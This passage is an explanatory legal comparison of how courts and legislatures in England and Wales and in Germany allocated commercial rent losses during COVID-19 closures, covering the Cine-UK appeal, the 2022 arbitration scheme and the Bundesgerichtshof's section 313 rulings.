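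WeWork had paid its rent and service charges up to 30 June 2026 when the agency issued its latest accounts. Either party can end the sublease early under certain conditions. The agency would then have to look for another occupant, and it would owe Canary Wharf the full rent until June 2039 whether or not it found one.

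## COVID-19 and commercial rent in England and Wales (2020–2022)

On 21 March 2020 a single set of regulations closed England's cinemas, theatres, bingo halls, gyms and pubs, and limited restaurants to takeaway food. Wales made equivalent rules the same day. Staying open without a reasonable excuse was a criminal offence. Within a week the closures extended to most shops. English commercial leases usually require tenants to pay rent quarterly in advance, on fixed "quarter days". The next quarter day was 25 March, so tenants owed a full quarter's rent within days of losing most or all of their customers.

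### A moratorium that left the rent owing

The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law on that quarter day. Section 82 stopped landlords from forfeiting business leases (ending them and taking back the premises) over unpaid rent. This was a moratorium, a temporary legal bar on enforcing a debt or ending a contract for non-payment. The debt itself remains. Germany adopted a moratorium in the same month. The one in England and Wales was first due to expire at the end of June 2020, but ministers repeatedly extended it, finally to 25 March 2022. A second Act, passed in summer 2020, largely stopped landlords from winding up tenant companies over unpaid rent, and ministers also restricted landlords' power to seize a tenant's goods without going to court.

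The law firm Clifford Chance (2021) pointed out that landlords could still sue for unpaid rent as a debt and ask for judgment without a trial. A landlord who won could then send in bailiffs under a court writ. The moratorium therefore did much more to keep tenants in their premises than to protect their money.

Senior lawyers and ministers feared that mass default would lead to a very large number of claims. In April 2020 the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, a London research institute, published the first of its "Breathing Space" notes on the pandemic and commercial contracts. The contributors, who included Lord Phillips and Lord Neuberger, both former presidents of the Supreme Court, expected a surge in litigation and arbitration unless the parties had time and encouragement to negotiate first. In May the Cabinet Office issued guidance on responsible contractual behaviour,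 which asked businesses to be fair and reasonable in deciding whether to claim damages, end a contract or start proceedings.

The government then published a code of practice for commercial rent on 19 June 2020. The code was voluntary and did not change any lease. In it, the government urged landlords and tenants to negotiate rent-free periods and other relief, but said that tenants who could pay in full should do so.

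### Three tenants, one hearing

Landlords began to sue within months. Two associated companies that held buildings for property funds, Bank of New York Mellon (International) and AEW UK REIT, claimed rent due from March 2020. Their tenants included Cine-UK, with a multiplex cinema in Bristol; Mecca Bingo, with a bingo hall in Dagenham; and Sports Direct, with a shop in Blackpool.

The claims went to a High Court master, a judicial officer who decides many cases without a full trial. Dagnall (2021), in *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd & Ors v Cine-UK Ltd & Ors*, wrote that he had found several claims on the same point in the court's electronic files and heard them together to avoid inconsistent results. He gave parties to similar claims elsewhere the chance to join, but none did.

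Only a fourth tenant, the nightclub operator Deltic, pleaded that the closures had frustrated its leases altogether. It dismissed its solicitors, did not appear at the hearing in November, and settled in December. So no tenant's lawyer argued for full frustration, though the master dealt with it anyway.

The landlords wanted summary judgment, which a court gives when a defence has no real prospect of success and there is no other compelling reason for a trial. The tenants argued that a trial was needed because the leases were in standard form and the answer would affect a huge number of other premises. Dagnall agreed that the same issues might arise in "very very many" leases, but he thought this favoured deciding the case without a trial. The parties disputed almost no facts, a trial would produce no new evidence, and landlords, investors and tenants all needed to know soon whether the rent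 was due. The scale of the event led him to decide the case faster but did not affect who bore the loss.

Cine-UK's lawyer also complained that the landlords had demanded full payment and ignored the June code. Dagnall answered that the code was voluntary, and that Parliament had restricted several of a landlord's remedies but not the claim for debt. When he asked the lawyers for all three tenants whether their clients were unable to pay, none would say so. Tenants who could afford their rent were expected to pay it under the code, so the code was little use to any of them.

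### How long a closure frustrates a lease

The master accepted much of what a tenant would have needed to show to establish frustration. The pandemic was "unprecedented", at least in modern times, although earlier outbreaks such as SARS had made something like it foreseeable. A forced closure could in principle frustrate a lease, especially where the lease allowed only uses that had become impossible in practice.

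In Canary Wharf v EMA, the tenant's right to sublet was central. Dagnall did not mention subletting in his reasons on frustration, and a right to sublet a cinema for leisure use would have been worth little while the law kept leisure businesses shut. Following the House of Lords in *Panalpina*, he compared the likely length of the interruption with the term that would remain afterwards, and then asked whether the lease had become radically different. A court has to judge the length as reasonable business people would have seen it at each stage, without hindsight. He thought they would never have expected it to last more than 18 months.

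The table compares the three leases with the Hull warehouse lease in *Panalpina*, where the interruption lasted about 20 months. The last column is calculated from the lease dates.

| Premises | Length of lease | Left when closure began | Left after the expected closure | Share of the remaining term lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cine-UK, Bristol | 35 years from May 1999 | 14 years | 12.5 years | about 11% |
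| Mecca, Dagenham | 15 years from September 2017 | 12.5 years | 11 years | about 12% |
| Sports Direct, Blackpool | 15 years from October 2007 | 2.5 years | 1 year | about 60% |
| Panalpina, Hull | 10 years from January 1974 | 4.5 years | 3 years | about 36% |

Cine-UK and Mecca had much weaker cases than Panalpina, which had lost, but Sports Direct's was harder to dismiss. Dagnall accepted that its proportion was worse than Panalpina's, but said that a year was still a significant period. The Blackpool shop had opened for part of 2020 and could trade again from April 2021, with about 18 months of the lease left.

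He added a point that nobody seems to have raised in *Panalpina*. All three tenants had a statutory right to renew their leases when they expired, or to receive compensation if the landlord refused on certain grounds. Frustration would have ended that right along with the lease. He concluded that when a tenant has renewal rights, the disruption must be even more serious before it becomes unjust to keep the lease in force. This makes sense, but it makes frustration harder to establish for the many business tenants who have such rights, whether or not they value them.

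The judge expressly left open whether a lease due to end during a lockdown could be frustrated. A trader who had taken a shop for three months in spring 2020 would have had a far better argument for frustration than any tenant in this hearing.

### Temporary frustration

None of the three tenants wanted to lose its lease, so Sports Direct argued that the closures had caused a "temporary frustration", which would suspend the lease and the rent until the premises could reopen. The other two tenants adopted this argument.

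Master Dagnall rejected temporary frustration for two reasons. Frustration discharges a contract permanently, and the closures fell short of the radical change it requires. He could not see how facts that did not support full frustration could support a temporary one. If English law had such a rule, he said, *Panalpina* would have been a classic case for it and the Lords would have decided it differently. Lord Simon had suggested in 1980 that the doctrine might become more flexible for leases, so that the parties could share the loss. Dagnall understood him to mean that Parliament would have to make the change.

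His first reason is hard to fault on precedent, but his second is less convincing in principle. He had just said that frustration needs a radical change partly because it ends the contract. If that is why the threshold is so high, a milder remedy that only paused the rent could reasonably have a lower one. But a master of the High Court could not create that remedy after the House of Lords had made a tenant pay full rent for a warehouse that lorries could not reach.

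The tenants also relied on the rule that the law excuses a party from doing something that has become illegal, but this failed because paying rent had never been illegal. In an earlier case about the department store John Lewis, a judge had excused a tenant from its promise to rebuild because planning law prevented it, but had said that such an excuse would be no defence to a claim for rent.

### The rent-suspension clause and the insurance

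Leases like these have a standard rent-suspension clause, which lawyers call a rent cesser clause. The tenant stops paying rent if an insured risk, such as fire, damages or destroys the premises so that nobody can use them. The landlord insures the building and, usually, three years' lost rent, and the tenant pays towards the premium.

The landlords' policy with the insurer Allianz also covered rent lost because of an outbreak of a notifiable disease within 25 miles. In January 2021 the Supreme Court decided, in a test case on business insurance, that almost identical wording could cover losses from the COVID-19 closures. The landlords therefore accepted that the disease was an insured risk under the leases. The tenants argued that they had helped pay for insurance against this event, so they should not have to pay the rent as well.

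Dagnall decided that "damaged" in the clause meant physical damage, because it stood next to "destroyed" and the surrounding clauses dealt with rebuilding. He acknowledged that this reading could have an odd result. Rent would stop if a fire damaged the wiring, but a tenant left without electricity by a power workers' strike, which two of the leases listed as an insured risk, would have to keep paying. He did not think this odd enough to change the meaning of the word.

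The policy did not help the tenants either. It covered rent the landlords had lost, and rent that a tenant still owes is not lost. The tenants' argument was circular, because the insurance applied only if their rent had stopped, and they relied on the insurance to prove that it had. Even if the disease cover had applied, it would have lasted only three months, with a cap of £100,000 for each loss in the first policy year.

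On this point, the tenants finally argued for an implied term, which a court adds to a contract only if it is so obvious that it goes without saying or if the contract would not work commercially without it. Their term would have required a landlord who chose to insure against disease to get cover for rent during any resulting closure. Dagnall thought such a term would have been "fair and reasonable and equitable", but that is not enough. The leases worked without it, and he said tenants could insure their own turnover under a business interruption policy. He relied on this possibility several times, although he had no evidence of what such policies covered when the parties signed the leases.

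He gave judgment for the landlords on 22 April 2021. Six days earlier, another High Court master had also ruled for a landlord, against the retailer The Fragrance Shop, in *Commerz Real v TFS Stores*.

### Cine-UK and the Trocadero on appeal

A third landlord won in September 2021. Picturehouse held two leases, granted in 1994 and 2014, of a cinema in the Trocadero Centre in central London. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Picturehouse had paid no rent since June 2020 and the landlord claimed £2.9 million. Trade was so poor that the cinema mostly stayed shut even when the rules let it open. Picturehouse therefore argued for a very wide implied term. It would have suspended the rent and service charge whenever the law closed the cinema or audiences were likely to fall below the level expected when the leases began, leaving the landlord to bear the risk of poor ticket sales.

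The deputy judge, Robin Vos, rejected this. Simkins' *Rent arrears* (2021) notes that he also refused Picturehouse's request to adjourn the case until the government had set up the arbitration scheme it had announced for pandemic arrears. Estates Gazette quotes him saying "There can be no general rule", much as Lord Justice Vaughan Williams had said in the coronation cases. But he also relied on a long line of decisions that a tenant's inability to use premises as intended is no defence to a claim for rent. He deducted £621,000 from the sum claimed, for insurance costs. In March 2025, Richards (2025) tried a High Court dispute between the same companies about insurance charges, in *London Trocadero (2015) LLP v Picturehouse Cinemas Limited & Ors*.

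Cine-UK and Picturehouse both belonged to the Cineworld group. The Court of Appeal heard their appeals together in June 2022 and dismissed both on 27 July. By then the tenants had dropped the argument of temporary frustration. Both argued for an implied term, as they had in the High Court, and only Cine-UK relied on the rent-suspension clause.

Both also relied on "failure of basis", under which a person can sometimes recover a payment if the basis on which they made it has failed. Picturehouse had argued this in the High Court. The argument was new for Cine-UK, according to *Bank of New York Mellon v Cine-UK Limited*, a note from Falcon Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented Cine-UK's landlord. The closest argument before the master had come from Sports Direct, which said it had received only part of what it was paying for. The master replied that English contract law has no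 free-standing rule to that effect.

According to *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd v Cine-UK Ltd*, a barrister's report of the appeal in Estates Gazette, the judges agreed with the master on the rent-suspension clause. They reasoned that a building cannot suffer financial damage and that it was the tenant who had suffered it.

They said that the leases worked without the implied term because the tenant bore the risk of being unable to use the premises. The term was not obvious either, because the landlord would have said no if asked at the start whether the rent should stop during a closure like this one. Even if both sides would have wanted to deal with a pandemic if they had thought of one, the tenants still had to show that there was only one way to deal with it, or that the parties would certainly have preferred one way to the others.

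Almost no tenant could meet that requirement. A landlord and tenant planning for a pandemic in 1999 might have agreed to stop the rent, halve it, postpone it, add the lost months to the end of the lease or buy joint insurance. With so many reasonable solutions, a tenant would have little chance of showing that its own was the obvious one.

The tenants' failure-of-basis argument was more ingenious. They accepted that it was not a direct defence to a claim for rent under a continuing lease, but argued that they would be entitled to recover any rent they paid for the months of illegality, and could set that claim off against the debt. Success would have left the lease intact with no rent due for the closed months, a result temporary frustration could not give them. The argument depended on showing that both sides had taken lawful use as a cinema to be fundamental to the rent.

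The Court of Appeal held that a tenant pays rent in return for the grant of the premises, which in these cases was for 35 years. The tenants' claim could not contradict leases that were still in force, so they had to show a gap in the leases, and the judges found none. The leases listed the events that would stop the rent, and closure by law was not one of them.

The judges did not decide whether a court could divide a lease into open and closed months, because the question mattered only if the basis had failed. Vos had thought it at least arguable that a court could.

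The most important finding was that the leases had no gap. The court read a list that includes fire and flood but omits epidemics as a decision that the tenant bears the risk of epidemics. The landlords had the better argument, although the tenants could fairly object that the clause was standard wording and nobody had made any such decision. Since *Paradine v Jane*, a tenant's promise to pay rent has been unconditional unless the lease qualifies it. The rent-suspension clause is an exception to that rule, so the tenant must still pay rent in any situation the clause doesn't cover. The same reasoning would apply to almost any standard commercial lease, so the appeal settled the position for far more tenants and landlords than Canary Wharf's case had.

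### Arbitration under the 2022 Act

Before the Court of Appeal ruled, Parliament had passed the Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022, which gave arbitrators a power the judges did not have, to adjust what a tenant owed. The Act came into force on 24 March 2022, the day before the ban on forfeiture expired.

The Act covered only "protected rent debts", owed by tenants whose business or premises the pandemic regulations had required to close, at least in part, for some time after 21 March 2020. The protected debt included unpaid rent, service charges, insurance charges and interest for the whole period until the last specific restrictions on that business ended. The latest possible end date was 18 July 2021 in England and 7 August 2021 in Wales. A cinema's protected debt could therefore include rent for the summer of 2020, when it could have opened but its operator did not think it worthwhile.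 A company whose office stood empty because its staff were working from home had no protected debt, because the regulations had not required the office to close.

Either party could refer the debt to an approved arbitration body within six months. In the meantime the landlord could not sue for it, forfeit the lease over it or seize the tenant's goods. Landlords had previously been able to sue, as they did in the cases against Cine-UK and Picturehouse. Courts also had to pause claims issued on or after 10 November 2021 for protected rent if either party asked.

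Arbitrators had to dismiss a reference if the parties had already settled, or if the tenant's business was not viable and would not become viable even with relief. To judge viability, they looked at the tenant's assets and debts, its past rent payments and the effect of the pandemic on its trade. They had to ignore the possibility that the tenant might borrow money or restructure.

If the case went further, the Act set two principles in order of priority. First, an award should keep the tenant's business viable, or make it viable again, as far as this was consistent with keeping the landlord solvent. Second, and subject to the first, the tenant should pay in full and without delay. A landlord counted as solvent unless it was, or was likely to become, unable to pay its debts as they fell due. The arbitrator could write off all or part of the debt, reduce the interest, or allow up to 24 months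 to pay.

The parties made formal offers, with evidence. If both offers were consistent with the principles, the arbitrator had to choose the more consistent one. If only one was consistent, the arbitrator had to award it, and if neither was, the arbitrator could write a different award. This gave each side a reason to make a moderate offer, since the arbitrator would probably reject an extreme one in favour of the other side's.

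Landlords had grounds for complaint because the Act protected them only against insolvency. A well-funded landlord could in theory lose all the arrears to keep a tenant's business going. For tenants, the problem was that relief depended on need. Cine-UK, Mecca and Sports Direct had all declined to say that they could not pay, so an arbitrator would have had little reason to reduce what they owed. The Act used the closures, which affected all these tenants, to decide who could apply, but the amount of relief depended on each tenant's own accounts.

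The scheme also came late. Arbitrators had issued their first decision by July 2022 (Osborne Clarke, *Court of Appeal rules in favour of landlord in Covid-19 arrears claim*, 2022), and the period for new references ended that September.

### Which of these did most of the work

Private settlement probably resolved more arrears than the courts and arbitrators together. Falcon Chambers reports that many landlords and tenants had come to terms even before the government announced its plan for arbitration. This is the impression of barristers who acted for a landlord, and there is no public record of settlements to confirm it. But other facts also suggest that settlement was common. Parliament designed the 2022 scheme for the debts that remained, and barred arbitrators from reopening settlements. The tenants who litigated to judgment were large chains that did not claim they were unable to pay,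 while Deltic, which made the most far-reaching argument, settled.

The moratorium gave landlords and tenants time to negotiate. Without it, a landlord could have evicted a closed restaurant in April 2020, before anyone knew how long the closures would last and more than a year before the first High Court decision on pandemic rent. The courts' firm approach to rent affected negotiations even before that decision. *Panalpina* had been the law since 1980, so any competent adviser could tell a tenant in the first week that it would almost certainly still owe the rent. Landlords negotiated from that position, but gave up money because a weakened tenant was often better than an empty shop.

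This division of labour disadvantaged tenants, who had to ask for relief as a favour. A landlord that could find another tenant, or that thought its tenant could pay, had no need to agree. Bank of New York Mellon and AEW refused concessions and recovered in full. They owed duties to the investors behind their funds, and it is hard to say that they should have subsidised a national retailer or a cinema group that would not claim to need the money. A small tenant with the same kind of landlord would have had to wait two years for the right to put its accounts before an arbitrator.

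A solicitor at Pinsent Masons expected the Court of Appeal's ruling of 27 July 2022 to lead tenants to choose arbitration over litigation. Tenants who still owed lockdown rent on that date had about eight weeks left to apply for arbitration.

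## Germany's statutory presumption and the Federal Court of Justice (2020–2024)

Saxony closed most of its shops on 19 March 2020, two days before England closed its cinemas, gyms and pubs. Section 313 of the German Civil Code gave Saxon tenants a possible remedy that English tenants lacked, because it lets a court adjust a contract whose basis has changed. But it was unclear whether a closed shop met the section's conditions, or how far the rent should fall if it did. The Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), the country's highest civil court, answered both questions in January 2022, after the Bundestag (parliament) had legislated on business leases twice in 2020.

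### The moratorium and the divided courts

The Bundestag's first measure was a moratorium in the Act of 27 March 2020. Landlords could not terminate a lease over rent for April, May or June 2020 that the tenant had failed to pay because of the pandemic. This protection, which became section 2 of Article 240 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code, covered both homes and business premises and lasted until 30 June 2022. Tenants still owed the rent. The same Act allowed consumers and very small businesses to postpone payment under some other continuing contracts, but the Bundestag deliberately gave tenants no such right.

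The moratorium did not settle how much rent a closed shop owed, and the lower courts disagreed. The regional court Munich II held in October 2020 that the Bundestag had regulated the pandemic's effects on leases completely, so section 313 could not help a tenant. Most appeal courts thought the general law still applied but differed on which part. The appeal court in Nuremberg and the regional court in Kaiserslautern treated a closure order as a defect in the premises, which reduces the rent automatically under German tenancy law. Appeal courts in Munich, Karlsruhe, Berlin, Schleswig and Frankfurt rejected that view. Among the courts that turned to section 313, those in Berlin and Cologne favoured halving the rent, while those in Munich, Karlsruhe and Hamm wanted to weigh each tenant's circumstances.

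The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) rejected the Munich II view in *Urteil XII ZR 8/21* (2022). It pointed out that the moratorium restricts only the landlord's right to give notice. The legislative papers described tenants as still bound to pay "under general principles", and section 313 is one of those principles. If the moratorium were a complete set of rules, a law meant to protect tenants would have placed the whole risk of the closures on them. The court found no sign that the Bundestag had wanted this, and thought it unlikely in an Act passed so quickly.

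### What the presumption covers

In November 2020 the justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, announced a clarification for business tenants. According to a motion by the opposition Free Democrats (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), she wanted pandemic restrictions to count "regularly" as a disruption of the basis of a lease. The governing parties added a clause on this to a bill about the discharge of personal debts in insolvency. The committee had already heard experts on that bill in September, before her announcement. The Bundestag passed the bill on 17 December, as JD Supra's *Covid-19 Update* reports, and the Federal Council, which represents the states, raised no objection.

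The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur weiteren Verkürzung des Restschuldbefreiungsverfahrens und zur Anpassung pandemiebedingter Vorschriften* (2020) added the clause as section 7 of Article 240, with effect from 31 December 2020. It applies when state measures against COVID-19 prevent a tenant from using land or premises, other than homes, for its business, or allow use "only with considerable restriction". A court must then presume that a circumstance on which the lease was based "has seriously changed after the conclusion of the contract", though the landlord may try to disprove this. A second paragraph extends the rule to leases that also entitle the tenant to the profits of the property.

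The presumption covers only the first of the three elements of section 313. It does not help the tenant show the other two, that the parties would have made a different contract had they foreseen the closures and that holding the tenant to the full rent is unreasonable. It also leaves open whether a court should change the rent and by how much. Lambrecht's announcement had sounded more generous because it used the phrase "a disruption of the basis", the usual name for the whole of section 313.

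According to *Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Hirte, Brunner and colleagues, 2020), the legal affairs committee wanted to end the uncertainty about whether section 313 applied, strengthen the bargaining position of business tenants and encourage landlords and tenants to negotiate. A tenant's ordinary rights over defects would still take priority over section 313.

The same Act also added section 44 to the Introductory Act to the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires courts to give priority to cases about adjusting business rents because of the pandemic and to handle them quickly. An early first hearing should take place within a month after the court serves the claim on the defendant. Hirte and colleagues write that the duty applies at every level of court, even if the tenant raises adjustment only as a defence to a claim for rent. The committee borrowed the idea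 from existing rules on disputes about children and on evictions.

Even so, the case that settled the law, over the rent for April 2020, moved slowly. The regional court in Chemnitz decided it in August 2020, before the new rule existed, and the Dresden appeal court followed in February 2021. The Bundesgerichtshof did not rule until January 2022, when it sent the case back to Dresden.

### A clothes shop in Saxony

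The tenant had leased a building and parking spaces in September 2013, solely for use as a shop selling clothes and everyday goods. The rent was €7,854 a month. Two successive orders from the Saxon social affairs ministry kept the shop closed from 19 March to 19 April 2020. The tenant had already paid for March. On 24 March it wrote to tell the landlord that it would not pay for April, and it paid the rent in full again from May.

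The tenant argued that it owed no rent for days when the shop was closed, which included the first 19 days of April. It offset the rent for the other 11 days against what it said it had overpaid for 13 closed days in March, which by its own calculation left it slightly in credit. The landlord claimed the full €7,854, and the Chemnitz court agreed.

The Dresden appeal court instead halved the rent for each closed day. The table shows its calculation, with the daily figures worked out from the monthly rent.

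| | March 2020 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the month | 31 | 30 |
| Closed days | 13 (19–31 March) | 19 (1–19 April) |
| Full rent per day | €253.35 | €261.80 |
| Reduction per closed day | €126.68 | €130.90 |
| Total reduction | €1,646.81 | €2,487.10 |
| Rent due for the month | €6,207.19 | €5,366.90 |

Because the tenant had paid the full rent for March, it had overpaid by €1,646.81. The court deducted this from the €5,366.90 due for April, leaving €3,720.09 to pay. The 32 days of closure reduced the tenant's rent by €4,133.91 in total, a little over half a month's rent.

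The Dresden court reasoned that the pandemic had disturbed the wider basis of the contract, meaning the general order of society. Neither party had caused or foreseen this, so the law could not put the risk on either of them alone, and the court found it appropriate to split the burden equally. It did not need to know how much the shop had lost. It also left open whether state aid would have changed the result, because it could not establish that either side had received any.

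Both sides appealed, since the landlord still wanted the full rent and the tenant still wanted to pay nothing.

### Why a closure order is not a defect

The tenant could have avoided paying rent entirely by showing that the shop was defective or that the landlord had been unable to provide it, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected both arguments. An official restriction counts as a defect only if it arises from the condition or location of the particular premises. The Saxon orders applied to nearly every shop in the state, regardless of location, and were meant to keep customers from meeting. The landlord had also performed its side of the lease by handing over a usable building and keeping it available.

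The judges accepted that an obstacle outside the building can be a defect. Public works that make a shop hard to reach may count, because they are connected with the shop's location. On that reasoning Panalpina, whose lorries could not reach its warehouse, might have had a better case in Germany than the shops that closed in 2020.

A First World War precedent also favoured the tenant. After the police banned dancing, the Reichsgericht held that an inn let mainly for dances had lost its character as a dance hall and was therefore defective. The Bundesgerichtshof declined to follow this because its own case law had since given more weight to how a commercial lease divides the risks. The Reichsgericht had also decided its wartime cases before it developed the doctrine of the basis of the contract, which now offers a fairer way to deal with war or a pandemic. A finding of defect would have reduced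 the rent automatically, regardless of how badly the tenant had suffered.

### The risk that neither side had taken

That left section 313, whose first element was easily met because neither party in 2013 had imagined a pandemic in which the state would close the shop. The judges agreed with the Dresden court that the closures had disturbed the wider basis of the contract.

The landlord replied that the lease put the risk on the tenant. One clause ruled out any rent reduction or damages if the power or water failed, or if "floods or other catastrophes" occurred. The judges held that the clause covered only claims about defects and claims for damages, and that a tenant who gave those up had not agreed to bear the risk of a worldwide pandemic alone. They found that the parties had not allocated this risk, even though the Saxon lease expressly mentioned catastrophes. In the Cine-UK appeal, by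 contrast, England's Court of Appeal treated the lease's list of events that suspended rent as complete and left every other risk with the tenant.

The second element, whether the parties would have agreed on different terms, was also easier for a German tenant to prove. The judges assumed that honest parties who had thought of a closure in 2013 would have provided for some adjustment of the rent. They did not have to decide which adjustment, because this element of section 313 requires only that the contract would have been different. In England, the variety of possible solutions had helped to defeat the tenants' argument for an implied term.

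The judges confirmed that a business tenant ordinarily bears the use risk, even if a new law or an official order damages its trade. A pandemic closure went beyond that risk, because the tenant's loss came from the state's intervention in the whole of economic and social life, for which neither party was responsible, and not from a poor business decision or a disappointed hope of profit. The judges called this a general risk of life, which a lease does not allocate without an express term, so as a rule neither party has to bear it alone.

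The German judges let the scale of the crisis change their starting point, but not decide what the tenant had to pay. If a new regulation merely made one kind of shop less profitable, the tenant would normally have to bear the loss. Because the closures were part of a crisis that touched everyone, the tenant no longer had to carry the whole risk. Mr Justice Marcus Smith had given the size of Brexit no such weight.

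### Why not half

The Dresden court had found that neither party bore the risk alone and gone straight to an equal split. The Bundesgerichtshof held that this skipped the third element of section 313, which allows a court to adjust a contract only if keeping to its terms would be unreasonable for the party seeking relief, given all the circumstances of the individual case. A tenant that lost very little can reasonably be expected to pay its rent even though the closure was nobody's fault. If a tenant lost a great deal but received public money to make up for it, a lower rent would overcompensate it.

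A court therefore has to weigh:

- the tenant's losses from the closure and how long it lasted, which usually means the fall in turnover at those particular premises and not across the tenant's whole group
- whatever the tenant did, or could have done, to limit the loss
- state aid paid to make up for the closure, though not loans, because the tenant has to repay them
- payments from the tenant's business insurance, if the insurer is liable
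- the landlord's interests.

The tenant does not have to show that the closure threatened its survival, whereas relief under the English arbitration scheme of 2022 depended on whether the tenant's business was viable. In Germany, Cine-UK, Mecca and Sports Direct could each have asked for a reduction based on what each closed site had lost, however healthy its corporate group was.

A tenant that relies on section 313 has to prove that paying the full rent would be unreasonable. It must show its losses from the closure and the reasonable efforts it made to offset them. If it says it received no state aid, it must prove that it tried to get some, or the court treats it as though it had received the aid. The landlord has to prove only its own counter-arguments, for example that the tenant's losses had some cause other than the pandemic.

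The Dresden court had made none of the necessary findings. It did not know how far the shop's turnover had fallen, and it had left the question of state aid open although the parties disagreed about it. The Bundesgerichtshof added that the tenant had withheld only the April rent and paid for the rest of 2020 in full, so the Dresden judges should have asked whether the closure had hurt the business enough to make the April rent unreasonable. The later payments are fair evidence, but using them this way means that tenants that resumed payment promptly to keep on good terms with their landlords gave those landlords an argument against any reduction.

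There is a strong practical case for Dresden's method, because any landlord and tenant could have worked out the result themselves from the lease and a calendar. The list of factors requires turnover figures, aid applications and insurance policies, and in a dispute over €4,133.91 the lawyers can easily cost more than the amount at stake. With thousands of similar disputes, a rough rule that everyone can apply may produce more justice overall than a precise one if few people can afford the precise one.

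But a court would have had trouble adopting a fixed equal split, because section 313 requires judges to consider all the circumstances of the individual case. Legislators can set rates, as the German parliament did for mortgages in 1925, but the Bundestag did not write one into section 7 in December 2020, so the judges were right to reject the flat half. Scholars still argue over whether a shared disaster calls for an equal split.

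### How much the presumption achieved

The judgment itself gives critics good grounds for calling section 7 almost empty. The Bundesgerichtshof described the section's content as narrowly limited. The judges said that the first element of section 313 is easily satisfied anyway if an event has disturbed the wider basis of a contract. Section 7 therefore presumed something that a tenant of a closed shop could easily prove. One legal writer had argued that section 7 could not apply to closures that ended before it came into force, which would have excluded the whole first lockdown. The judges did not need to decide this point, because the outcome was the same with or without the section. The Dresden court had also mentioned section 7 only as extra support for a conclusion it had reached on other grounds.

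Section 7 removed the dispute in every case over whether section 313 could apply to closures. In October 2020 a court could still hold that the moratorium ruled out section 313 altogether. From 31 December landlords could hardly argue this, more than a year before the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that section 313 could apply. Section 7 also covered shops that stayed open under considerable restrictions, though their tenants may have found it harder to show a serious change than tenants whose shops had to close.

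The legislative materials for section 7 may have mattered more than its text. According to these materials, burdens from the state's pandemic measures normally belong to neither the landlord's nor the tenant's sphere, unless the lease provides otherwise. The section itself does not include this statement, but the Bundesgerichtshof cited it when it held that the tenant did not bear the risk alone. That point was much more contested than whether circumstances had changed.

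Section 7 did very little to help courts decide cases. It left open whether to halve the rent, and the appeal courts kept disagreeing about that through 2021. The committee mainly hoped it would help tenants in negotiations, where a small change in the law can have a large effect because landlords do not want to test a new rule at their own expense. That is plausible, but nobody has published figures that show it.

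The little available evidence predates the statutory presumption. Two trade associations, HDE for retailers and ZIA for the property industry, had already agreed a code of conduct on rent reductions. In their Bundestag motion, the Free Democrats repeated a report that many of the reductions landlords had granted exceeded those in the code. If so, landlords and tenants had bargained a good deal without a presumption, much as they had in England. The report does not show how many tenants got no reduction.

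Official figures do not show how many tenants relied on the presumption, how many went to court or how much rent landlords gave up. The Act that created section 7 required the government to assess the effects of only one of its parts, the shorter route to debt discharge, so in its evaluation the government counted monthly insolvency applications and did not examine business leases (Bundesregierung, 2024).

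Pandemic disputes dominated the Federal Court of Justice's rulings on business leases from 2021 to 2023, according to *Aktuelle Rechtsprechung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum Gewerberaummietrecht*, a lecture by Günter, a judge on the panel that decided the 2022 case. By the time of his lecture, the panel was issuing few full judgments and mostly dealing with requests for permission to appeal, most of which failed.

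### Hotels, gyms and weddings

The panel issued another pandemic judgment on 24 January 2024, with a very different outcome. A coach tour operator had booked rooms and meals at a hotel in Lower Saxony for two trips in the second half of March 2020 and had paid €8,426.40 in advance. On 18 March, the day before the first group was due, the district banned hotels from accommodating tourists. The hotel cancelled, turned the prepayment into a credit for a later booking and asked the operator to suggest new dates, but the operator wanted its money back.

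Günter explains that the operator won because the ban made it unlawful for the hotel to provide the rooms, and under the Civil Code a party that cannot perform loses its claim to payment and has to return what it has received. The ban was temporary, but the operator had booked for particular dates and already had passengers for its season-opening trips, so it did not have to accept a postponement. The hotel asked the court to adjust the contract under section 313. The judges refused because that section deals with contracts that have become unbalanced, and both sides' obligations had already ended. The hotel also failed to show that the operator had cancelled first in a telephone call on 17 March. That would have mattered because the booking terms imposed heavy charges for late cancellation.

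The tour operator therefore recovered everything, while the clothes shop could at best have its rent reduced, because the orders were worded differently. Saxony had forbidden shops to open, which stopped the tenant from trading but did not stop the landlord from letting the building. The district in Lower Saxony had forbidden hotels to take in tourists, which stopped the hotel itself from performing. The judges said it made no difference whether the state had also banned coach tours. If it had banned only the tours, the rooms would have stayed available and the operator would have been in much the same position as the shop. Health officials writing emergency orders in March 2020 are very unlikely to have meant to decide who would pay for the empty rooms.

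The Bundesgerichtshof treated gyms like hotels, holding in 2022 that a closed gym could not provide what its members were paying for. In such cases the loss falls entirely on one side. Schmidt observes that the German rules on failed performance are all-or-nothing if bearing a risk is understood narrowly.

*Vergütung einer Hochzeitsfotografin trotz coronabedingter Verlegung des Hochzeitstermins* (Vomberg, 2023) describes a case in which a wedding photographer kept most of her fee. A couple had hired her for €2,463.70 to photograph their church wedding, with 104 guests, on 1 August 2020, and had paid half in advance. They postponed the wedding for a year because of pandemic restrictions, then chose the photographer from their civil ceremony instead and asked for their money back.

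The couple lost in every court, and the final judgment came on 27 April 2023. The rules in Hesse at the time allowed church services and parties of up to 250 people if guests could keep 1.5 metres apart. Photographing a wedding was therefore still possible, even though the wedding the couple wanted had become impractical. The judges held that a court must first try to fill the gap in a contract by asking what reasonable parties would have agreed, so they did not reach section 313. They thought such parties would have kept the same photographer for the new date, since she wanted to earn her fee and the couple wanted photographs. The couple's preference for another photographer had nothing to do with the pandemic. The couple did not get back the €1,231.70 they had paid and owed the photographer another €551.45.

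The judgment is persuasive on its facts. If both sides can still carry out the contract a year later, postponement leaves them with a smaller loss than any division of the price would. Postponement is also a third way of handling a failed assumption, alongside discharge and a change in the rent. It was available only because the wedding was still going ahead, whereas a clothes shop cannot move its April 2020 trade to the following April.

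### Contracts made after the crisis began

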